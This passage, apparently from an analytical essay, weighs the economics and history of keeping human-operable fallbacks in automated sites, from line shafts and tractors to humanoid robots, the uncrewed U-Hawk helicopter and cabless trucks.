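An owner may want people to be able to step in when the machines fail. Suppose this fallback would shorten outages enough to be worth $500,000 a year to the warehouse owner. The machine-only layout then saves a net $1.5 million a year, with a present value of about $12.8 million. Converting the old site becomes even less attractive, but the machine-only layout is still almost $10 million better at the new site. The fallback would have to be worth about $1.65 million a year to change the decision there.

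The fallback may well be worth that much to society. If the warehouse supplies medicines to hospitals, an outage loses the owner some sales but could do far more harm to the hospitals and their patients. Suppose the fallback saves them $1.5 million a year. Its total value is then $2 million, which cancels the entire saving from the machine-only layout. Society would be better off with a warehouse that people could run, but the owner would still profit from building the machine-only one.

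Contracts can close part of this gap. The hospitals could demand a penalty for late deliveries, or pay more to a supplier that keeps a manual fallback. But the hospitals can bargain only over failures they foresee, and an owner who goes bankrupt may never pay the penalty.

The gap between what a human fallback is worth to the public and to a site's owner is probably widest for failures that hit many sites at once. If one warehouse stops, others can take its orders, so the public hardly needs it to have a fallback. If a faulty update stops every warehouse that uses the same software, the few that people can still run become extremely valuable. But each owner has decided whether to keep a fallback based on their own losses. Training raises a similar problem, because an owner who pays to keep workers' skills up can lose those workers to a competitor.

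### Where the choice comes up soonest

Because machine-only designs have such an advantage at new sites, the pace of change depends partly on how often owners have to buy again. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, assumes the following service lives when it estimates the country's stock of capital:

| Asset | Service life in years |
|---|---|
| Packaged software | 3 |
| Custom and in-house software | 5 |
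| Heavy trucks and buses | 9–14 |
| Factory machinery | 12–27 |
| Airline aircraft | 25 |
| Factory buildings | 31 |
| Office buildings | 36 |
| Warehouses | 40 |
| Power industry structures | 45 |

Some of these figures rest on thin or old evidence. BEA set the software lives by judgment in 1999, and many of the figures for buildings come from studies in the 1960s and 1970s. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that software will usually be due for replacement first, then trucks, then most machinery, and then buildings. Poleg's charts, based on BEA data, show a similar contrast in spending. In 2024, investment in software, research and other intellectual property equaled 29.6 percent of the existing stock, about seven times the rate for structures.

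An asset with a short life comes up for redesign sooner, but the redesign also has less time to pay for itself. At a discount rate of 8 percent, saving $2 million a year is worth $5.2 million over three years and $22.5 million over thirty. Unlike warehouse owners, software companies can add commands for agents without tearing anything down.

Some software lasts much longer than BEA assumes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Information Technology* (2025) that the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization were between 23 and 60 years old. Agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten systems GAO singled out in 2019 by February 2025. GAO was looking for the worst cases, so these ages are not typical. But the systems support work such as tax processing and health care, where a long interruption would be serious.

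Many buildings are also old. In the US Energy Information Administration's *2018 Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey* (2020), the median commercial building dated from 1982, and only a quarter had been built since 2000. The survey covers offices and warehouses but not factories. A robot that can work only in new buildings could not be used in most of this space for decades, which is the strongest practical argument for humanoids.

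A factory building can outlive one or two generations of machinery. When a machine wears out, the owner has to buy another, and a model without controls for people may cost little extra or even less. But the new machine must still exchange parts with the machines around it, and if workers or humanoids tend those, they need aisles and controls they can reach. Replacing machines one at a time therefore tends to preserve the layout, even if some of the machines lose their controls, while a new building lets the owner change everything at once.

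US companies have often made that larger decision in recent years. They spent $219.5 billion on factory buildings in 2025, up from $81.6 billion in 2021, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. Adjusted for prices, this investment fell by about a quarter between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 but remained almost 50 percent above its 2017 level, according to BEA's *Real Private Fixed Investment Quantity Index*. A factory that opens in 2026 and lasts 31 years will still be in use in 2057, about two decades after the period for which RethinkX is confident that humanoids will dominate. Its owner has to decide on floors, ceilings and aisles now, without knowing which robots will be cheapest for most of the building's life.

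## How long earlier machines kept to surroundings made for older ones

American factory owners faced a similar choice in the 1890s, when they could buy electric motors but owned buildings laid out around steam engines. Most fitted the motors to their existing buildings. Farmers later did much the same with tractors. Both histories help test the premise that fitting machines to existing equipment will long remain cheaper than rebuilding.

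### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and that a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room.

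Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners initially put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms. An owner who regretted such a change could presumably have reconnected a steam engine to the same shafts.

The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Owners could now shut down one department while another kept running, and they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even a 25 percent saving lowered those costs by less than 1 percent.

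Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that belts had filled. A professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These figures came from early adopters, who may have had the most to gain. Still, a 25 percent rise in output would cut the cost of labor and machinery per product by a fifth, far more than the coal was worth.

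According to Devine, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, more than 30 years after the first motors. Even then, some older plants kept their line shafts, and a shoe factory in Maine used them until 1962.

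David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and toolmakers had to redesign their products. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for individual motors.

For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. New layouts explain only part of the increase. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier and companies reorganized their workforces.

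FAI compares humanoids to electric motors installed in unchanged factories. In 1909 a quarter of factory power was already electric, but most of the rebuilding was still to come. If the comparison holds, the number of humanoids at work will be a poor guide to how long human-compatible layouts will last.

The comparison has a serious limit because people still ran the machines after electrification replaced the shafts. Rebuilt factories were brighter and cleaner, and workers could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to shift a belt. Electrification therefore shows that owners eventually rebuild when the gains are large enough, but it does not show that rebuilding makes a factory harder for people to run.

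### From harness to power take-off

Early tractor makers tried to fit their machines to farmers' habits as well as their equipment. The LaCrosse Model M of 1920 had reins instead of a steering wheel. The driver sat on the implement behind the tractor, snapped both reins to start, pulled one to turn and pulled both to stop. Farm Collector's *Convincing Horse Farmers to Switch to Power Farming* describes several such tractors, the last from around 1940, and concludes that none sold very well.

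General Motors tried the same idea in 1919 with the Samson Iron Horse. According to Farm Collector's *Birth of the Iron Horse*, the machine tipped over easily, its canvas belts often failed, and most farmers who liked driving horses still wanted real ones. The company had thousands unsold when it quit the business. A farm depression in 1921 also hurt sales, so the failure doesn't prove that familiar controls had no value.

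Later tractors could use equipment that horses could not. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was among the first with a power take-off, a spinning shaft that drives the moving parts of a towed machine. Horses can pull a harvester but can't turn that shaft. Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, which Ford sold on its tractors from 1939, lets the tractor carry an implement and lift it hydraulically. An implement built for this hitch doesn't need its own wheels, and horses can't hold it up.

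The Farmall was also the first tractor that could both plow and cultivate between rows of growing crops. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that such general-purpose models rose from nothing before 1924 to 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Their figures for the country as a whole show a slower change:

| Year | Tractors' share of the pulling power on US farms |
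|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% |
| 1930 | 40% |
| 1940 | 65% |
| 1950 | 88% |
| 1960 | 97% |

Horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Tractors reached about one million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million by 1960, when fewer than 3 million draft animals remained.

For much of this period, farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this mainly to jobs that tractors could not yet do well. Tractors took over these jobs one at a time as they improved. General-purpose designs let them cultivate, rubber tires made them useful for hauling, and the power take-off helped with the harvest. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. Factories may similarly use both robots and people while robots can do most jobs but not all.

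Falling prices for horses and feed also kept horses in use. By 1925 the price of a grown horse, adjusted for inflation, was less than half its 1915 level, and tractors helped make feed cheaper by freeing land that had grown it. Farmers who already owned horses had little reason to hurry to replace them. But if raising a colt to working age costs $100 and a grown horse sells for $80, farmers may keep buying horses while breeders lose money on each one. Olmstead and Rhode find that the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising it fell sharply in the early 1920s, along with the breeding rate, when farms still had about 20 million working animals.

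The number of people who can run a plant by hand could shrink in the same way. An employer might keep experienced operators for another twenty years but stop training new ones, so the decline would show up in the number of trainees long before it showed up in the number of operators.

### A keyboard layout and a row of digits

Some old interfaces have lasted much longer. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, and most people who type in English still use it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it the standard example of lock-in, in which an early choice persists even though a better one is available. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, touch typing locked in the layout through three conditions: typists' skills and keyboards had to match, each additional user made the common layout more worthwhile for others, and the investment was hard to reverse.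 Retraining a typist takes weeks, far longer than buying a new keyboard.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the evidence for the main rival, the Dvorak layout, was weak, partly because Dvorak himself appeared to have been involved in some of the tests. They also cited a 1956 US government study that found no case for retraining typists. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, describing QWERTY and its French and German variants as highly efficient solutions to the problems their users faced.

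The two sides disagree about whether the market made a mistake, but a small advantage would not have displaced QWERTY either way. Suppose a new layout saves 5 percent of typing time and takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who types for two hours a day would save six minutes a day and need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to recover the time spent learning, even if every keyboard they used offered the new layout.

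QWERTY is weaker evidence that human interfaces will survive than its age suggests. Human typists are hard to retrain, but an AI agent could learn another layout from a software update, or send text to a program without a keyboard. If people stopped typing, the main reason for keeping QWERTY would disappear.

The digits printed under a barcode are a better example of a fallback for people. Supermarkets have scanned barcodes since 1974, and scanners don't need the digits. But if a packet is crumpled and the scanner can't read the bars, the cashier can type in the number. In the 12-digit code common in North America, the last digit is calculated from the other eleven, so the checkout computer can reject any entry with one wrong digit.

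The digits use only a little ink and a few millimeters of packaging, so a manufacturer that left them off would gain almost nothing and would inconvenience every shop that sold its products. But they are only a partial fallback. They identify the product but don't give its price, so they are of little help if the shop's computers are down.

### When an old interface lasts

Four differences help explain why the keyboard layout and the digits survived while line shafts and most horse-drawn implements did not:

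| Old interface | Cost of keeping it | Use | Standard shared by many owners | Gain from replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line shafts | High | Constant | No | Large |
| Horse-drawn implements | Rose as tractors improved | Daily, then rare | Only in part | Large |
| QWERTY | Very low | Constant | Yes | Small or disputed |
| Barcode digits | Very low | Rare | Yes | Almost none |

Frequent use does little to protect a design from replacement. Line shafts turned all day and still disappeared, while barcode digits survive although cashiers seldom need them. Use matters more when it maintains a skill, as daily typing does for QWERTY. The costs and gains fit the break-even rule for rebuilding, because owners kept what was cheap to keep and replaced what prevented a much better layout.

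A shared standard takes the decision to change away from any single owner. A factory owner could remove the shafts without asking anyone because they ended at the factory's own walls, but a railway company that changes the width of its track can no longer exchange trains with its neighbors. *Path Dependence* notes that new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* uses game theory to describe how, unless the gain from a new technology exceeds the cost of switching, everyone may stay with the old one even if all would be better off had they chosen differently.

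If this pattern holds, handwheels on valves and printed labels will probably survive, because they cost little and rarely get in a machine's way. Truck cabs are much less likely to survive. They add weight and take up space, and a freight company can do without them as long as its trucks still fit the roads and loading docks that others use. Aisles and stairs inside a private warehouse are also at risk, especially at a new site. The cheap parts may survive without the expensive ones, which would make it harder for people to take over again if, for example, workers couldn't reach a handwheel.

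Four cases can't show how often old interfaces survive. Line shafts and horse-drawn implements, which were replaced, and QWERTY, which survived, are all well known because of those outcomes. If AI speeds up the design of new equipment, as Drexler expects, the period of compatibility could be much shorter than the three decades or so that factories took, though old buildings and slow construction would still delay the change.

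The comparison with horses is weakest on who decides, because horses had no say in whether farms kept equipment made for them. People set safety rules, buy the products and own the sites. They can pay for manual controls that bring the owner no profit, or require them by law, as European rules already require banks to provide certain interfaces. But the farmers who gave up horses also had a choice, and most chose tractors, despite the Horse Association of America's warning that they would lose their self-sufficiency because they could no longer grow their own power and fuel.

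Many farmers were also fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode think slowed the change. By 1999 American farms had more than 3.2 million horses and similar animals, more than in 1960, but almost all were for recreation. People may keep some skills alive by driving cars or using hand tools for pleasure. Running an economy on those skills would take far more people and equipment than hobbies would, just as farming with horses in 1923 took 20.7 million working animals.

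## Robots at work in places built for people

Farmers got the most out of tractors only after buying implements made for tractors. Makers of humanoid robots promise to spare owners that second purchase, because a robot shaped like a person should be able to use existing equipment as it is. Engineers have been testing this idea for more than twenty years.

### A robot in the driver's seat

In December 2002, a humanoid robot called HRP-1S sat in a commercial backhoe, drove it and dug with it outdoors. The robot was 1.6 meters tall, weighed 117 kilograms and wore clothing to protect it from rain and dust. It was one of seven robots from a five-year, $38.2 million Japanese project, according to ENR, a construction magazine.

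Engineers had already tried building remote control into backhoes. In *Success in Having a Humanoid Robot Drive an Industrial Vehicle Outdoors* (2003), AIST, the public research institute that wrote the robot's control software, gives two reasons for using a humanoid instead. It could drive any industrial vehicle without changes to the vehicle, and it could climb down to check the site or make a simple repair. The same team had already used a humanoid to operate a forklift.

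A person can still drive a backhoe that a humanoid robot operates from the driver's seat. The same is true of a backhoe with a remote-control kit, which can leave the seat in place. Whether the robot is cheaper depends on how many vehicles have to work at once. Suppose a kit costs $30,000 and a humanoid $100,000. On a site with ten different vehicles that take turns, one humanoid costs a third as much as ten kits. If all ten have to dig at the same time, the owner needs ten humanoids, which cost $1 million, compared with $300,000 for the kits.

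The backhoe needed no changes, but a person controlled the robot remotely, engineers had to protect it from the seat's vibration, and it could not yet board the vehicle by itself.

### Human tools in a disaster zone

The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident gave engineers a more urgent reason to build robots that could use human equipment. People could not safely enter parts of the plant, where the doors, valves and stairs were made for them. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a competition for robots that could work in such places, Scientific American reported.

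Twenty-three teams took part in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in California in June 2015. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, running on its own batteries while the organizers disrupted its communications, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). People controlled the robots from a distance, with some help from the robots' own software. The winner was DRC-HUBO, from the South Korean university KAIST, which finished all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum timed each part of its run:

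| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle | Just over 1 minute |
| Get out of the vehicle | Under 4 minutes |
| Open a door and go through | Under 2 minutes |
| Turn a valve | About 3 minutes |
| Cut a hole in a wall with a drill | About 11 minutes |
| Move a plug to another socket | 13.5 minutes |
| Get through rubble | Under 5 minutes |
| Climb stairs | Under 7 minutes |

The robot spent more than half of the run on the drill and the plug, so it spent more time handling small objects than moving around. Only two other teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

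The rules allowed some modifications to the vehicle, and KAIST put a metal device with two levers on the floor for DRC-HUBO. When the robot pressed one lever, a cable made the other press the accelerator. Two other teams added a handle for their robots to hold while driving. A mechanic could presumably reverse these minor changes in minutes, but they show that even a custom-built robot, which KAIST's lead engineer valued at $500,000 to $1 million, didn't fit a driver's seat exactly.

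In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimeters and fell. A person would hardly notice either difference, and places built for people are full of such small variations. The human operators also caused many problems, and all of the top six teams made major operating errors.

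Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Many needed people to rescue them, which would have defeated the purpose of sending robots into a contaminated site. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that, of the teams that attempted every task, only two, including their own, would have been useful in a real disaster. They thought none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima.

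### Humanoids at BMW and in warehouses

A decade later, companies began using humanoids on production lines. In 2025 Figure 02, a robot made by the Californian company Figure AI, worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW Group reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars in ten months.

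The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 operating hours, according to Electric Cars Report, or about three parts per car and one part every 50 seconds. Ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months would total about 2,150 hours, so the robot either didn't keep that schedule for the whole period or stood idle for much of it. Even so, 1,250 hours of one repetitive job on a working line is far more than a demonstration, though it is little evidence of whether the same robot could do the other jobs in the plant.

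The body shop was also an easy place to start. BMW chose it partly because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new technology, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives*. Figure 02 therefore had to work around other machines at least as much as around people. Its successor, Figure 03, may face a harder test. BMW was expanding its trials in June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026), and Figure 03 is to work in Spartanburg's assembly and logistics hall.

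Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics in Oregon, has worked many more hours. By September 2026 it had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, including a Toyota plant in Canada and warehouses run by GXO, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That equals about 31 years of full-time work by one person. The figure comes from Agility, which was about to sell shares to the public. The version in use was known mainly for stacking plastic bins. Agility had only about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025, but it reports about $300 million in orders spread over several years.

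All of those robots had to work behind physical barriers, so a warehouse may have to add walls for humanoids even if it can keep its shelves. Agility's chief business officer said that a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs its own "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls." If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square meters, not counting the aisles between them.

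Once the robot is off, a worker can still step inside the wall and stack the same bins by hand. But while the robot is running, nobody can help it with an awkward item or use the space for something else, so the owner loses much of the benefit of a layout that suits people. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded Rethink Robotics and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, asks why not build a special-purpose machine that works in the dark if people aren't going to share the space.

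### Why a walking robot needs a fence

The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor then brakes and stays where it is. But a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

The danger grows quickly with size. A robot s times as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has s³ times the mass. A robot twice as tall therefore weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that its motors must put in at least eight times as much energy to keep it upright. The energy released by a simple fall is proportional to mass times height, so it grows as s⁴ and is 16 times as large for the taller robot.

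Brooks adds that a falling robot's legs can swing fast enough to injure someone, because the motors have just pumped energy into them to try to regain balance. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. People who kept that distance could not pass one in an ordinary corridor, even though the robot itself would fit.

Existing safety standards don't cover this problem. The industrial robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) leaves out the risks of moving around, ISO's driverless truck standard excludes machines that balance themselves, and its service robot standard leaves out industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap by covering industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

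The new standard was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had advanced to the next stage, a committee draft, but it still has to go through a wider vote before ISO can publish it. A planned second part will cover how to install such robots safely at a particular site.

Even when finished, the standard will not cover many of the places where a humanoid might be most useful. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, which excludes homes, shops and hospital wards. It also leaves out the hazards of explosive atmospheres and nuclear sites. Using a humanoid to turn valves in a refinery, or to work in a damaged reactor like those at Fukushima, would require other safety rules as well.

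China has moved faster on some points. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on April 1, 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, about half the pace of a strolling adult, as one of the drafters explained to Beijing Daily (2026) in *From “Each in Its Own Words” to “Comparable by the Same Measure”*. The robots should also grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 percent of the time. The drafter calls such figures a minimum, but they are low for production work, since a robot that barely met the standard could fail to grasp 100 of every 1,000 parts.

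An international standard for legged robots, published in September 2026, sets out how to test their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles (Li, 2026, *World's First International Standard for Legged Robots Published*). Because these tests measure performance, a robot could do well on all three and still be unsafe to stand next to.

Agility hopes to remove the barriers with its next model, Digit 5, which is due to ship in 2027. The robot can stop or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby. Sitting is a sensible answer to the power problem because a seated robot doesn't have nearly as far to fall. But sitting down takes time and depends on the sensors, motors and software all working. Agility has therefore added a separate system from another company, which includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots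 Safe, Not Just One*).

Nobody has yet shown over years of use that these measures are enough. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that several makers expect their humanoids to leave their enclosures within about 18 months, but that the standards are far from ready. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in their systems for learning from failures. His company has an interest in saying so, but a home with children, pets and clutter is harder to prepare for than a warehouse.

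### Wheels, grippers and a forecast

Makers can avoid much of this trouble by replacing the legs with a broad, heavy base on several wheels. A robot built this way doesn't have to balance, so it can simply stop when it loses power. It can't climb stairs, but it can still use worktops and hand tools.

DRC-HUBO, an early compromise between legs and wheels, had wheels on its knees and did most of the DARPA course kneeling, standing up only for the plug task and the stairs. Its designer, Jun Ho Oh, said of walking robots that when "one single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic." Atkeson and colleagues found that robots combining legs and wheels did very well on flat floors. But three robots with wheels or four legs attempted neither the stairs nor the rough ground, and several wheeled or tracked robots fell or nearly fell.

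BMW is now testing both kinds of body. At its plant in Leipzig, Germany, it is trying AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the technology company Hexagon. BMW first tested the robot in December 2025 and had begun a pilot phase in battery assembly and component manufacturing by June 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). BMWBlog reports that BMW wants two of these robots in full production by the end of the year. The robot in the Siemens trial in Erlangen also had wheels, and it worked next to people.

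Brooks expects the whole industry to go this way. He predicts that in about fifteen years there will be plenty of humanoids, but most won't look like people or today's models. First they will get wheels. Then some will have one arm and some three, many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have cameras in their hands. People will still call them humanoids, much as they now say "flying car" for electric aircraft that can't drive on a road.

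AEON and the Siemens robot already fit the forecast. Digit 5 partly fits it, since it walks on two legs but has an interchangeable hand that can be a paddle, a pincher, a claw or five fingers. Brooks's reasoning about hands is also persuasive. Engineers have built hands with jointed fingers for decades, but he knows of none strong and durable enough for industrial use. By contrast, one German company sells more than 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper. He thinks videos of people at work won't teach robots to be dexterous, because the videos don't capture what the hand feels.

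Other evidence favors legs and hands. Agility's orders are for a robot with legs, and BMW is extending its work with Figure's walking robots after a pilot it considers a success. Figure 02 loaded 90,000 parts with five-fingered hands, though Brooks could fairly reply that simple grippers already do well at loading one kind of part. He also wrote that walking robots won't be certified to work among people until someone invents a safer way for them to walk. A commenter under his essay, apparently from Agility, called 24 months a conservative estimate for getting the company's robot out of its enclosure in industry. Digit 5 will put that disagreement to the test. Brooks's company sells wheeled robots, so he has a commercial reason for his view, as Moulin has for his. But Moulin allows that legs may be worth having in tight spaces with unpredictable terrain.

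If Brooks is right, robots may also lead to changes in products. Brooks describes how soft shipping bags and suction grippers developed together, because a suction cup can pick up a soft package faster than anything else can. People can also pick up these bags easily, but a heavy crate with a smooth lid and no handles would suit a suction cup just as well and be hard for a worker to lift.

### Buildings that suit both

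Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which paid for HRP-1S, now promotes "robot-friendly" buildings, shops and factories, where modest changes to the surroundings allow simpler robots to do the work. One aim is a common way for robots from different makers to call elevators, so that each combination of robot and building doesn't need a custom link.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, opened a similar headquarters near Seoul in 2022. Wheeled robots bring parcels, coffee and lunches to the staff. They travel between floors in elevators reserved for them, and most of their computing is done on separate computers, which they reach over the building's wireless network. Thousands of people work in the building and use its ordinary doors, stairs and elevators.

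Elevators show why an owner might adapt a building for robots instead of buying humanoids. Suppose adding a button-pressing arm to a delivery robot costs $5,000, and a wireless link to the elevator costs $20,000. Arms for two robots would cost $10,000, which is less than the link, but arms for thirty would cost $150,000, so the link would be much cheaper.

The link leaves the buttons in place, and removing them would save almost nothing while people still ride the elevator. Level floors and automatic doors also help people with wheelchairs and carts. These design changes give robots access without taking it away from people. But if a building has elevators that only robots can use and the robots fail, staff would have to carry the parcels up in the passenger elevators. That would be a nuisance in an office. It could be serious in a hospital that had sized its passenger elevators on the assumption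 that robots would move all the linen, meals and medicines separately.

### A person behind the robot

People can also use equipment built for humans by operating a robot remotely. A nuclear technician could turn a valve in a room too radioactive to enter, and someone who can't lift a crate could move one from home. Employers can hire operators who live far from the site. If the robot's own planning fails but its body still works, a remote operator may be able to finish the job.

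How direct that control is depends on what the operator can command. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators at the DARPA finals wanted several levels of control, so that they could move a single joint, choose where a hand or foot should go, or select a whole task. Moving a joint is much closer to direct control than selecting a task, which is mediated control. But no operator can balance a two-legged robot by adjusting its joints one at a time, so the balancing software has to keep working. A robot on a stable wheeled base is a better fallback because it needs less software between the person and the tool.

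Remote operators are also slow. DRC-HUBO took 13.5 minutes to move a plug that a person in the room could have moved in seconds. Robots and their controls have improved much since 2015, but the operator's sense of touch is still poor. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, lists the common limits: no feeling of force at the wrist, little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing, and precision of only about 1 to 3 centimeters. That is enough for folding towels but far short of what a worker needs to use a screwdriver. A plant that relied on remote operators after a software failure might therefore run at a small fraction of its normal output. If the site has kept its aisles, lights and handles, people can walk in and do the work better by hand.

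Developers also use remote operation to train robots. An operator repeats an action hundreds of times, often for 10 to 30 seconds each time, and a neural network learns to copy the recorded actions. Hexagon's robot needs as few as 20 demonstrations to learn a task, according to BMWBlog. The better this works, the fewer operators a company needs. People could still be able to steer a company's thousand robots remotely, but only a handful would have any experience doing so.

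## Vehicles, aircraft and factories with no place for an operator

A humanoid that drives a backhoe leaves the controls in place for a person. Engineers who build automation into the vehicle can keep those controls or remove them. Sikorsky, a US helicopter maker owned by Lockheed Martin, has tried both options with the Black Hawk.

### The Black Hawk with and without a cockpit

Sikorsky's autonomy system, Matrix, can fly an aircraft from takeoff to landing. The company has tested it on a modified S-76B helicopter and on a Black Hawk with a cockpit switch that sets the number of pilots. At Fort Campbell, Kentucky, a pilot turned this switch from two to zero, got out and walked away. The helicopter then ran through its checklist, started its engines and took off with no one aboard, according to Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX™ Technology*. Pilots could still fly it on the next trip.

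The U-Hawk, which Sikorsky unveiled in October 2025, has nowhere for a pilot to sit. To build it, engineers removed the cockpit, all the seats and the crew stations from a former Army Black Hawk, put two powered doors and a loading ramp in the nose, and replaced the conventional flight controls with electronic ones. These changes created 25 percent more cargo space, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Converts BLACK HAWK® Into U-Hawk™, A Battle-Ready Autonomous UAS* (2025).

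The extra space doesn't let the helicopter lift more. According to TWZ's *UH-60 Black Hawk Cargo Drone With Clamshell Nose Breaks Cover*, its maximum load is 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms), roughly the same as a crewed Black Hawk's. The U-Hawk has room for four standard military containers, some of them slung underneath, while a crewed Black Hawk carries two, so it saves flights only when the containers are light enough. If each weighs 2,000 pounds, the U-Hawk can deliver forty in ten flights instead of twenty. If each weighs 4,000 pounds, it can lift only two at a time and needs as many flights as the crewed version.

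Leaving people out also makes the electronics cheaper. Igor Cherepinsky of Sikorsky told TWZ that the U-Hawk's control computers cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with hundreds of thousands on an aircraft approved to carry people. Part of the saving comes from designing the computers in-house. An army that later wanted pilots back would need a new cockpit and presumably new computers.

One operator can command the U-Hawk from start-up to shutdown with a tablet. The operator enters a destination and mission goals, and Matrix plans the route and flies it using cameras and other sensors, so the operator's control is mediated. An operator on the ground can also use the helicopter as a crane to move loads around a field, or hand it over to a command center that can set speeds and altitudes in more detail. Even that is not flying by hand, and Sikorsky has not described a backup that would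 work without Matrix. The company promotes the tablet as quick to learn for people without aviation skills.

The U-Hawk is still a prototype. Sikorsky was finishing the first one in March 2026, according to AIN's *Three Sikorsky Demonstrators Target First Flights in 2026* (2026). In October, *Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070* (Valduga, 2026) reported that its first flight was still due before the end of the year, and news coverage through early December doesn't mention one. Sikorsky paid for the work itself. When the company unveiled the aircraft, Shephard Media's *AUSA 2025* (2025) noted no apparent requirement for such a large uncrewed aircraft.

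The US Army's program keeps the cockpit. In March 2026 the Army received a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot at the controls, and it wants to develop an autonomy kit for its entire fleet of hundreds, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). The Army expects to fly some version of the helicopter until at least 2070, so if the kit works, most automated Black Hawks could still have pilot seats for decades. But the Army is also retiring hundreds of the older model that Sikorsky converts into the U-Hawk, so a shortage of airframes wouldn't limit U-Hawk production.

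### Trucks without cabs

Road freight shows the same split, with more companies on each side:

| Truck | Cab | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Einride | No | A few in service at each site |
| Humble Hauler | No | Prototype, with pilot tests due in 2026 |
| Voltempo | No | In development, with a prototype due in September 2027 |
| Aurora's second generation | Yes | 200 planned by the end of 2026 |
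| Volvo VNL Autonomous | Yes | Carrying freight in Texas |

Einride's truck has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, according to electrive's *Humble Robotics plans autonomous container truck without driver's cabin*. The company has used it in Europe and the United States, but in small numbers. Its chief executive, Roozbeh Charli, told the investor EQT that Einride was moving on from single-digit deployments of autonomous vehicles at one location. *Cab-less trucks face a real-world freight test in Ohio* (Knutsson, 2026) describes the two trucks in Ohio as a proof of concept.

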